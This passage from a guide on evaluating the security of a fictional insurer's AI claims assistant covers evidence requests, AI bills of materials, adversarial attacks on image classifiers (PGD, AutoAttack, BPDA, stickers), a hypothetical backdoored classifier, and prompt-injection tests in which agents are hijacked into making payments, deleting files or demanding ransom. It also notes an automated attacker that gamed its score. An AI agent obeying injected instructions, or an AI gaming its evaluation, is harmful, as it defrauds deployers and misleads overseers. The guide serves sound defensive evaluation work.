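Supplying all eleven items would be a heavy burden for a small deployer. One respondent in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues warned against "over-burdening low risk systems". The insurer should supply the live configuration, tool permissions, hashes and change history first, since its own staff could probably export them in a day or two. Regrading photographs takes far more work. The evaluator could start with a few hundred and continue only if the labels look wrong or the contractor's records have gaps.

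### How well founded the list is

There is no agreed standard for what evidence an evaluator should request. Owotogbe and colleagues found no earlier study that had derived a general list for robustness audits from published research, so they tried to produce one. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and extracted 43 "meta-requirements", which state what any robustness audit should cover without prescribing a method. One is that an access policy should name the datasets, source code, logs, internal test results and other artefacts that an auditor needs.

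Then 128 practitioners rated each requirement on a five-point scale. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". Agreement with individual requirements ranged from 71.9% to 88.3%. It was 86.7% for documenting risks, evidence and conclusions, 84.4% for logging the evidence needed to diagnose failures, 81.3% for recording where data came from, and 79.7% for defining the auditor's access.

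None of the 43 requirements dealt specifically with the supply chain. Two respondents pointed this out in their closing comments, one by raising third-party risks and auditors' restricted access to outside components, and the other by asking for guidance on auditing foundation models and third-party APIs. The researchers found support for a 44th requirement when they went back to the 74 studies, but they added it after the survey closed, so nobody rated it. It requires auditors to identify the external models, data, software, services and infrastructure that a system depends on, assess how their failure or change could affect it, and state how limited access restricts the conclusion. This may be the most important of the 44 for the insurer, because all four developers of its models are third parties.

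The survey is weaker support than its size suggests. The researchers invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn, and 143 (8.3%) replied. Of the 128 whose answers they kept, 57% were aged 18 to 24. About four in ten had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and about as many had one to three years. Respondents may also have agreed more readily to requirements such as good audit logs because someone else would pay for them. Most importantly, Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that they have not evaluated the requirements in real audits. An evaluator can reasonably use the list to check a request for gaps, but it is much less useful for deciding which items to drop when money runs short.

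### How strong each piece of evidence is

Answers that cover every line of the request can still differ widely in how much confidence they justify. As a rule of thumb, rather than a published scale, an evaluator can rank the evidence from weakest to strongest: a supplier's statement, a document, a log, a signed record, and a result that the evaluator reproduced. The payment limit illustrates the differences, because the insurer could offer all five kinds of evidence for it.

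**A supplier's statement.** The software firm that installed the payment tool writes that the model can't pay more than €2,000 without human approval. The writer may be honest and well informed, but may also be remembering an older version, and has an interest in keeping the customer happy.

A design specification from March sets the limit at €2,000. Engineers wrote it to guide their work months before anyone planned an evaluation, so they had little reason to misstate the limit. But it describes only what they intended to build, and someone may have changed the limit since.

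The payment server's log shows 6,200 automatic payments over six months, the largest of them €1,996. The evaluator can check the log against the insurer's bank statements in case an administrator edited it. The log doesn't show that the server would have rejected a payment of €5,000, because the model may never have submitted a request that large. A log that included rejected requests would be better.

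When release 4.2 went live, the insurer's deployment software wrote all the settings, including the limit, to a file and signed it with a cryptographic key. The evaluator can check whose key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show that the settings were right or that the payment server is using them.

The evaluator reproduces the result on a test copy by making the model request €2,000.01, then €5,000, then two payments of €1,500 on a single claim. The server refuses the two large payments and the second €1,500 payment. Nothing else in the file covers split payments, which a fraudster would surely try. The result applies to the test copy, so the evaluator still has to confirm that the live system has the same settings.

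The ranks compare evidence for the same fact. A reproduced result about the payment limit does not support a claim about training data. Evidence for some facts cannot reach the top rank. Nobody can rerun the months in which claims handlers labelled photographs, so a label history that the contractor's software signed at the time may be the best possible evidence. A letter about the labelling that the contractor signs today is still a statement, however strong the cryptographic signature.

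The evaluator can write the rank beside each finding. If a report lists "payment limit: reproduced" and "training labels: supplier's statement", the reader knows to question the finding about training labels.

### Using a bill of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software, including the components inside those components. When someone reports a flaw in a widely used library, an organisation with good SBOMs can search them to find where it uses that library. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026 with 17 partner agencies, replaces a US list from 2021. It sets out 17 data fields, such as a component's name, version, producer and hash, along with practices for keeping an SBOM current. The fields apply to all software, including AI, but none is specific to AI. CISA refers readers to a G7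 list for AI-specific fields.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group released that list, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, in May 2026. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries published it with the European Commission. It supplements the general SBOM, which covers the web server and the code libraries, by adding the models and datasets, so the insurer needs both. The G7 list is especially important for AI because the CISA document lets an SBOM exclude files that aren't code, and whoever writes the SBOM could leave out model weights on that basis.

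The G7 list has 50 elements in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Fields of most use to an evaluator | Use in assessing the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10 elements) | Author, signature, timestamp, generation context | Find out who made the list, and whether it predates release 4.2 |
| System level properties (9) | Components, version, data flow, data usage | Trace how a claimant's text reaches the model and how the model reaches the payment tool |
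| Models (13) | Producer, version, hash, description with lineage, training properties | Match the files on the server to the list, and trace the 4-bit copy to its original |
| Dataset properties (10) | Provenance, hash, content, dependency relationship | Check that the 80,000 photographs on file are the set the contractor used |
| Infrastructure (2) | Software, hardware | Identify the libraries that load the models and look up their known flaws |
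| Security properties (4) | Controls, compliance, vulnerability references | Learn which filters to attack and where suppliers publish known flaws |
| Key performance indicators (2) | Security metrics, operational performance | Find earlier robustness figures, then ask for the raw logs behind them |

The generation context records when in the software's life someone made the list. A list made from the source code alone would miss a file that an administrator later copied onto the server, so an evaluator will usually want one made from the installed system.

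The evaluator should also read the producer field carefully. CISA wants one producer for each component, whereas the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allows several for a model, including companies that took part in pre-training or fine-tuning. An entry for the insurer's language model that names only the original developer omits the volunteer who converted the weights, so the evaluator should ask the deployer to list every party that changed the file.

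None of the 50 elements names quantization, though it would fit naturally in the lineage part of the model description. The system prompt has no element of its own either. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered adding an element for a system's level of autonomy, which could have shown how much damage a compromise might do, but decided against it because jurisdictions may handle the matter differently. An insurer could therefore complete the whole list without disclosing that its model can pay out €2,000 on its own, so the evidence request lists configuration and tool permissions separately.

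The G7 elements are voluntary and, according to the document, "do not create requirements, standards, or legislation", though law in some jurisdictions may already require some of the same information. CISA cites one such law for general SBOMs, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects revisions to the G7 list because AI is developing so quickly (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). A contract that requires the list should therefore name the edition.

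Even a complete and accurate list doesn't show that the components are safe. CISA's reasoning for ordinary SBOMs is that if a newly reported flaw is in a component that isn't on the list, the recipient should be able to conclude that the flaw doesn't affect them. That inference depends on someone having found and published the flaw. The green-sticker backdoor exists in a single classifier that a contractor delivered to an insurer, and no public database describes it. The bill of materials would list the correct name, producer and hash for the compromised file. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group cautions that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient on its own and needs to be connected to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Those would help with a flawed library, but they wouldn't detect this backdoor.

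The list may also be wrong. CISA's document does not cover how to confirm that a list is accurate and complete, though it suggests using binary analysis tools or open-source repositories to detect unlisted components. A valid signature shows only that the list came from its author unaltered.

### How often a model's origins are on record

A deployer can fill in the lineage fields only if somebody recorded the lineage, which is uncommon among publicly shared models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face as of 8 August 2025. Only 7.1% of them listed any training dataset, and 29.6% listed a base model.

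The researchers were mainly interested in licences, and both figures need some care because they count only what uploaders enter in particular metadata fields. A developer who describes the training data in a separate paper counts as having declared nothing. The total also includes a great many models that hardly anyone uses, and fewer than 8% had received a single "like". When Jewitt and colleagues kept only models with at least one like and the models those derived from, they could link 39,942 of 152,246 (26%) to an identifiable dataset, including datasets declared by a model's ancestors. The popular models are evidently better documented, but the researchers still could not trace a dataset for about three in four.

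Even when uploaders name a dataset, it can't always be traced. Of the 12,514 distinct dataset names they gave, the researchers could match 10,193 to a dataset on the site, which leaves nearly a fifth unmatched. Information also disappears as components pass from one organisation to the next. Among 2,104 links between a properly licensed model and an application using it, only 5.75% kept the model's copyright notice. Although a copyright notice isn't security evidence, it is short and the licence requires people to keep it, so a voluntary record of training data is unlikely to survive any better.

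An evaluator shouldn't treat a blank dataset field as suspicious in itself, since the field is blank for most models. But it means the insurer can't support any claim about the data behind its language model. The evaluator should also treat a filled-in base-model field with some caution, because the uploader typed it in. If the volunteer's page names the original model, that is a supplier's unverified claim until someone compares the files or repeats the conversion.

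### When the deployer only calls an API

The insurer has its model files, but many deployers rent a model through an API, sending each document to a provider's server and receiving an answer. If the insurer had done this, it would have no weights to inspect and no training records to request. The provider might tell it the hash of the model in use, but the insurer couldn't recompute that hash without the file, so it would have only the supplier's statement.

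The insurer could still supply a good deal of evidence. Its servers hold every document it sent, every answer it received, the time, and any version name the provider returned. It controls the system prompt, its own filters and the payment tool. It can also send the same 200 test documents every week and look for a sudden change in the answers. A change suggests that the provider altered something, although steady answers don't show that the model is the same. The evidence for the payment limit could be as strong as before, because the limit is on the insurer's side of the connection.

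An ordinary component list (SBOM) works poorly for this arrangement. CISA wants a new SBOM for each software version, but notes that cloud services change so often that delivering one each time may overwhelm both the producer and the operator. It suggests that customers could instead fetch snapshots through an API. How often this should happen, and whether SBOMs for cloud software need extra fields, are still open questions.

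For everything on the provider's side, the insurer depends on what its contract entitles it to. CISA advises organisations to address SBOM practices explicitly in any contract for supplying them. NIST's workshop report, numbered IR 8621, leaves the division of duties between suppliers and deployers unsettled, so each deployer has to negotiate its own. The insurer could ask a model provider for these terms, in which the periods are only examples:

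- The provider keeps a named model version available for a fixed time, and gives 30 days' notice before changing the model or its safety filters.
- It supplies a component list for each version and marks every missing entry as unknown or withheld.
- It reports any security incident that could affect the insurer within 72 hours of discovery, including incidents at its own suppliers.
- It keeps request logs for at least 12 months and hands over the insurer's own on request.
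- It permits the insurer's evaluator to attack the service within agreed limits, so that the provider doesn't close the account halfway through the test.
- It shows the evaluator the raw results of its own security tests, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.
- It answers an evaluator's written questions within a set time, and gives a reason if it refuses.

A large provider may reject most of this from a customer that handles 5,000 claims a month. The notice of changes and the permission to test are probably the most important terms to negotiate, because the insurer can't tell when its test results are out of date without notice, and the evaluator may not be able to produce any results without permission. If the provider refuses both, the insurer could look for another provider or lower the payment limit until it could afford an unexpected failure.

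The contractor that trained the classifier has less bargaining power, so the insurer can ask it for more, and should do so before paying the final invoice. The contract could require the contractor to supply the full label history, the training code and a hash of every file at delivery, and to get equivalent records from its own suppliers.

The insurer has no contract with the volunteer, so the volunteer doesn't have to report faults, answer emails or provide a record of the conversion. The practical remedy is to download the original weights and repeat the conversion in-house. This removes the volunteer from the supply chain, but the insurer still knows no more about the original developer's training data.

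A signed contract shows only that the supplier promised to report incidents. A supplier that has reported none may have had none, or it may have ignored the clause. An evaluator can ask the supplier for its incident list and compare it with the notices the insurer received.

### Recording what stays unknown

Some requests for evidence will fail, and the reason matters. CISA tells SBOM authors to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld, a distinction the 2021 list didn't make. If the contractor doesn't know who labelled a batch of photographs, its record-keeping was poor and it may be impossible to find out. If it knows but won't tell, the insurer can press it, offer confidentiality or draw its own conclusions. CISA also says that authors should have a process for handling questions about redacted security information, and that a recipient may consider an SBOM incomplete if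 the author withholds essential data.

Two further cases deserve their own labels. A record may have existed until somebody deleted it, as with upload logs older than 60 days, or the supplier may never reply, so the evaluator can't tell whether the information exists. Writing "not available" for all of these cases would hide the differences.

Each entry should also state which claim the gap affects and what the evaluator did instead. Owotogbe and colleagues ask for much the same in an access policy: it should identify each restriction, name any permitted alternative source, and explain how the restriction limits the conclusions. One of the insurer's entries might read:

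> The contractor knows who handled the labels for 6,400 of the 80,000 training photographs but withheld the names when asked on 5 and 12 October 2026, citing its confidentiality policy. The evaluator instead regraded 300 of these photographs and disagreed with 9 labels. This lets the evaluator estimate how many labels are wrong, but not tell whether one person entered the wrong ones, so deliberate poisoning remains possible.

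Nine disagreements in 300 is 3%, which might be ordinary carelessness or the work of one handler. The handlers' names would help to settle which, so the evaluator could reasonably ask the insurer to obtain them before the contractor trains the next version on the same photographs.

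## Testing classifiers against manipulated inputs

In the fictional example, the contractor reports that the damage classifier grades 91% of photographs correctly. The contractor measured this clean accuracy on unaltered photographs, so the figure is little help in predicting what happens when a claimant edits a photograph until the grade changes.

### Robust accuracy

Evaluators measure resistance to such editing as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier gets right even under the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. For n test photographs:

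RA(ε) = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[ f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ with d(xᵢ, x′) ≤ ε ]

Here xᵢ is one of the photographs, x′ is an altered version of it, yᵢ is the correct grade for xᵢ, and f(x′) is the grade the classifier gives x′. The function d measures how far apart two images are, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation bound, the largest distance allowed. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and Σ adds up the results for all the photographs.

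The usual choice for d is the ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. An image file normally stores each colour in each pixel as a number from 0 to 255. A bound of 4/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every number by up to 4, which people rarely notice. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a bound on it allows either large changes to a few pixels or tiny changes to many.

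Evaluators cannot test every permitted change to an input, as the definition requires, because even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which can be changed in too many combinations to try. Random trials can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out. Evaluators instead use an attack algorithm to search for a harmful change, and count an image as robust if the search fails. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it.

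### Running the test

The input changes allowed in a test should fit the attacker named in the security claim. A fraudulent claimant, for example, wants a higher damage grade and gains nothing from a lower one, so the evaluator should count errors that raise the grade separately from those that lower it. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle.

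They concede that small pixel changes are a very limited model of real attacks, but they think a classifier that fails against such changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. The measure does not cover some frauds. If a claimant edits a crushed door into the picture, a human handler would also grade the damage as severe, so the classifier has made no mistake. The insurer needs a different check for this kind of forgery.

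**Projected gradient descent (PGD)** is the standard attack for someone who has the weights. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the classifier's error would rise or fall as each pixel value changes. The attack starts from the original photograph or a random point near it, and repeats one step:

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η × sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) )

L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is, and ∇L is its gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel value, and η (eta) sets the size of the step. The projection, P, moves any value beyond the bound back to the bound. With a bound of 4/255 and a step of 1/255, a pixel value of 120 might rise to 121, 122, 123 and 124, then stay there even if further steps push it upwards.

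The number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD's progress often levels off after a few steps, and that a badly chosen step size or loss function can make the attack fail on a weak model.

**AutoAttack**, their remedy, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

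- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same method with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. When Croce and Hein tested 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Testers need several attacks because a single one can overestimate robustness. One model classified 89.48% of images correctly under the first attack and none under the second.

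The damage classifier has only three wrong grades for any photograph, so the evaluator would have to reduce the nine targets to three. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

**Black-box and transfer attacks** don't require the target's weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a substitute model, finds altered images that fool it, and tries them on the real target. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which uses simulated fog to attack classifiers of aerial and satellite images, treats black-box attacks as more practical because real attackers usually can't see inside the target. The insurer's claimant could easily try a transfer attack, since anybody can download the public base model and fine-tune it on photographs of cars.

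**An attack on the particular defence** comes last and takes the most skill. Suppose the insurer's upload page shrinks each photograph and recompresses it as a JPEG, which removes fine detail and some of the attacker's noise. JPEG compression rounds numbers off, so the gradient through it is zero or undefined and PGD has no direction to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gets around such steps with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real compression when computing the grade, but computes the gradient as though the compression had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to guide the attack over many steps.

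If the defence alters each image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. Other defences require other methods of attack, and evaluators of language models also need to tailor the attack to the defence.

### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Some defences stop projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks without making the classifier any better at classifying altered images. This is called gradient masking. Images that fool the classifier still exist, but the attacker can no longer find them by following the gradient.

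Developers can accidentally build a classifier that makes gradient-based attacks fail without being robust. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change which class scores highest, so the classifier's decisions stay the same. But the top probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. Croce and Hein showed this effect on a model with 81.30% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.67% under the first attack in AutoAttack, which uses that loss, but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. When they divided the model's scores by a constant, ordinary PGD estimated its robustness much more accurately.

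Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack may be failing for this reason:

- An attack that takes a single step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than attacks that use the weights.
- The attack doesn't reach 100% success even when it may change the image without limit.
- Random sampling finds harmful changes where the gradient attack found none.
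- A larger bound doesn't raise the success rate.

The second sign appears in Croce and Hein's results for the k-Winners-Take-All defence. The model kept 39.99% and 32.34% accuracy under the two gradient attacks based on PGD, but only 20.44% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The defence's own paper had reported 52.4%.

An evaluator who sees one of these signs should distrust the result and improve the attack. Seeing none of the five is weaker evidence that the result can be trusted. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case of masking.

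Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training, was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients. Under attack, it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes.

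Carlini and colleagues responded in 2019 with principles and a checklist for testing defences. The main principle was that withstanding existing attacks at their default settings is weak evidence of robustness, because their inventors tuned them against older defences. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) applies the checklist item by item in an appendix, and the items it lists include reporting clean accuracy, using a varied set of attacks and plotting attack success against the perturbation bound.

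In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But they broke all 13 recent defences they chose to test, using existing techniques. A common mistake in the defences' original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences.

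An evaluator shouldn't accept a contractor's claim to have "tested with adaptive attacks" without a record of which attacks it tried and how it adapted them to the defence. The contractor has a reason to stop looking for weaknesses once its attacks fail, which is probably the best argument for having an outsider do the testing.

### What the best classifiers achieve

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In late 2020 its best CIFAR-10 model reached 65.87% at an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. An ordinary model with 94.78% clean accuracy scored 0.00%.

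Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The leaders in that July 2026 paper were:

| Images and bound | Robust accuracy of the leader | Its clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
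| ImageNet (1,000 classes of larger photographs), ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The top ImageNet model on the leaderboard misclassifies about 38% of photographs when an attacker makes changes that people would barely see, and about 21% with no attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so later models may have done better.

The last two columns matter to anyone considering a robust model. Part of the gap arises from the robust models' weaker designs, but when Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points on average. If the insurer's classifier lost that much, it would misgrade about 425 more of its 5,000 claims a month, while the earlier guess was that 50 claims a month would involve an attack. The drop in accuracy could be quite different for a classifier that assigns four grades of car damage,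 and a successful fraud costs more than most honest errors. But on these numbers, the insurer would probably do better to keep the ordinary classifier and limit what a damage grade can trigger.

### A guarantee from random noise

AutoAttack can show that a classifier is weak, but never that no harmful change exists. A certificate can, within limits. The most widely known method is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen and colleagues published the standard guarantee in 2019. The deployer adds random noise to many copies of a photograph, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common grade. A small change to the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a clear majority. The certified radius is:

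R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the noise. The probabilities that a noisy copy receives the most common grade and the second most common grade are p_A and p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose the noise is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies are graded "minor" and 10% "moderate". The radius is then 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. No change to the input smaller than 0.64 in ℓ2 distance can alter the smoothed grade.

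That is a small radius for a photograph. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who spread the 0.64 evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image could change each value by less than half of one brightness level out of 255. Concentrating it all on a 10 by 10 pixel sticker would allow a change of about nine levels per value, which would hardly show. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't perceive, and that smoothing requires a lot of computation.

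The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so it does not apply if the insurer tests with noise and then turns the noise off to save money. It guarantees only that the grade is stable, so a wrong grade can also be certified. Because p_A and p_B must be estimated from noisy copies, the radius holds only with a stated confidence that depends on the number of copies.

A certified defence's guarantee covers only input changes within a set radius, so it doesn't extend to stickers, shadows, a new camera angle or a tampered model. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites a "Shadow Attack" that Ghiasi and colleagues designed to break certified defences. Such an attack can succeed without contradicting the proof if its changes fall outside the radius.

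### Stickers, lighting and recompression

Pixel noise changes the whole image a little, whereas a printed patch changes a small area a lot. A patch also has to work after a printer has altered its colours and a camera has photographed it from an unknown angle. However, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) recounts that even early attacks with noise across the whole image worked after researchers printed the altered images and photographed the prints. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the image file, though keeping an attack reliable under real conditions is still hard.

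Researchers have recently tried to make these tests more realistic. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) restricts its patches to colours measured from a real printer, and any evaluator who prints stickers could do the same. Attackers can also change the light on an object without touching it, as *CAPAA* (2025) does with a projector.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes clothes printed with a pattern meant to hide the wearer from software that detects people. The pattern was optimised against three defended models together. In physical tests, the attack success rate was 96.06% against the undefended model and above 64.84% against each of nine defended ones. The defences worked better when the wearer stood side-on to the camera, and their performance varied with distance, so a test at a single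 angle and distance could have been misleading.

These were all research models, not commercial products. There is much less public evidence about attacks on classifiers in commercial use, so an evaluator has no good basis for assuming that the 64.84% figure applies to an insurer's damage classifier. Adversarial training against pixel noise would not establish that the classifier resists other kinds of attack, because *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that the protection from adversarial training does not transfer from one threat model to another.

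A claimant who uploads a photo can edit its pixels after taking it, which somebody trying to fool a street camera cannot do. The upload page then shrinks and recompresses the file, which may wipe out the edits. An evaluator who feeds altered pixels straight to the classifier may therefore overestimate the danger from a careless attacker. But recompression is not a reliable defence, because an attacker who expects it can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to find edits that survive.

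### A test for the damage classifier

The insurer and the evaluator still need a security claim for photographs, which might read:

> The attacker is a claimant who can download the public base model but cannot access the contractor's weights, and who may upload up to ten versions of a photograph. When this attacker uses the upload page, the image classifier in release 4.2 grades minor or moderate damage as severe or total loss in no more than 5% of attacked claims.

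The evaluator could test it as follows:

| Test | Settings | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | 1,000 photographs that the contractor never used, 250 for each grade, with two handlers agreeing on each | Accuracy for each grade |
| PGD | ℓ∞ bound of 4/255, 100 steps, five random starts; repeated at 1/255, 8/255, 16/255 and with no limit | Robust accuracy at each bound |
| AutoAttack | ℓ∞ bound of 4/255, three target grades | Robust accuracy, and the result of each of the four attacks |
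| Transfer through the upload page | A substitute fine-tuned from the same base model on 5,000 other photographs; ten versions of each picture, designed to survive recompression | Photographs that receive a higher grade |
| Attack fitted to the defence | The contractor's weights, with BPDA through the shrinking and recompression | The same, as a guide to what a better-informed attacker could do |
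| Printed stickers | 40 lightly scratched cars, two phones, three distances, sunlight and garage light | Higher grades with the sticker, with a plain sticker of the same size, and with none |

The test includes a plain sticker because any unfamiliar object on a bumper might confuse the classifier, and the insurer would want to know whether the printed pattern made a difference. The evaluator should run the clean baseline, PGD and AutoAttack on the same 1,000 photographs so that the results are comparable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) does this with one random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images.

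Suppose the classifier correctly grades 890 of the 1,000 photographs when they are unaltered, 470 under PGD and 310 under AutoAttack. These results show that the model is fragile, but they aren't enough to judge the claim, because both attacks used weights that the claimant doesn't have. In the transfer test, which does test the claim directly, the classifier grades 35 of the 500 photographs of minor or moderate damage (7%) as severe or total loss in at least one of the ten versions.

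Nine of those 35 had received the higher grade before anyone altered them. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether to count such cases as adversarial examples. If the evaluator leaves them out, the rate is 26 in 491, or 5.3%, which is still above the threshold but too close to judge without a confidence interval.

A higher grade costs the insurer money only if it leads to a payment. The evaluator therefore attaches a €1,950 repair estimate to each of the 35 photographs and submits them to the test copy. The dummy tool records 21 payment requests, and the language model refers the other 14 claims to a handler. If the claim being tested had been about wrongful payments instead of wrong grades, the same attacks would have given a rate of 21 in 500, or 4.2%, which is below the threshold.

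## Testing language models and agents against adaptive attackers

A claimant who hides instructions in a repair estimate attacks the language model directly, unlike the claimant in the photograph test. Image attack methods don't transfer well to text, because words can't be changed in small steps as pixel values can, and a slight rewording can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend searching through ordinary text instead. Text attacks also have no perturbation bound, because a claimant may write anything that fits in the document. No text attack is as well established as AutoAttack is for images, so the result depends heavily on how the evaluator builds the test and how hard the attackers work.

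### Building the test

The evaluator first translates the protected outcome in the security claim into an event that a computer can record. For the fictional claims assistant, whose figures are again invented, the event is a payment request on an unsupported claim. Two claims handlers read every test file with the attacker's instructions removed and confirm that it should go to a human. Otherwise the evaluator might count a correct payment as a successful attack. The evaluator scores the payment request rather than the model's text, because the model might call a claim approved without using the payment tool, or recommend caution after requesting payment.

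The scenarios should use the system's own tools and documents. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by the US testing centre CAISI, shows that a ready-made set can miss attacks that work. CAISI started from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. In each scenario, an agent working on a user's task encounters data containing an attacker's instruction to do something else. AgentDojo had no scenarios in which the attacker tried to make the agent run malicious code, steal data in bulk or send automated phishing messages. CAISI added all three and frequently got the agent to carry them out.

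The insurer's list of outcomes might include paying an unsupported claim, paying into a new bank account and splitting one large payment into two. Evaluators need to measure the attack success rate for each outcome separately. Across five of CAISI's attack tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rates differed widely between tasks. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom.

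The evaluator writes 300 fraudulent claims and sets 200 of them aside. The attackers develop their methods on the other 100, so the final success rate, measured on the 200, shows whether an attack works on files they haven't seen. The evaluator also tests the assistant on 300 honest claims to measure its ordinary usefulness, because an assistant that refers every claim to a handler will never make a wrongful payment but is useless to the insurer. Defences can make an assistant less useful. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no added defence, and 39% with either of two injection detectors.

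The insurer's evaluator tries known attacks next because they are cheap, and the insurer can fix any fault they expose before paying for experts. Human testers and automated attackers then study the defence and adapt their attacks to it. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving the human attackers details of every defence in the system. The agreement should state how many hours, queries and submissions the attackers get, since a finding of no successful attacks means little without those limits. The evaluator might allow two testers ten working days, and an automated search 800 queries for each of the 100 development claims. The attackers then submit up to ten versions of each reserved claim through the upload page, as the security claim specifies.

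Finally, a person checks every recorded success, because automated attackers often find ways to raise their score without reaching the goal. Nasr and colleagues trained one that learned to repeat a string many times. This made the target model more likely to echo the string, which raised the attacker's score but gave no information about the defence. At the insurer, the checker reruns each successful file without the injected text. If the assistant still pays, it misjudged the claim and the injection didn't cause the payment.

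### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. The team used four search methods, each of which repeatedly proposes attacks, scores them, keeps the best and revises those.

- **Gradients.** The attacker uses the model's internals to choose replacement words one at a time. The researchers used this method against only one defence, RPO.
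- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking language model proposes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. The researchers ran 32 sessions per test case and adjusted the attacker's weights towards what had worked.
- **Evolutionary search.** One language model rewrites promising earlier attempts and another grades the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario.
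- **People.** More than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

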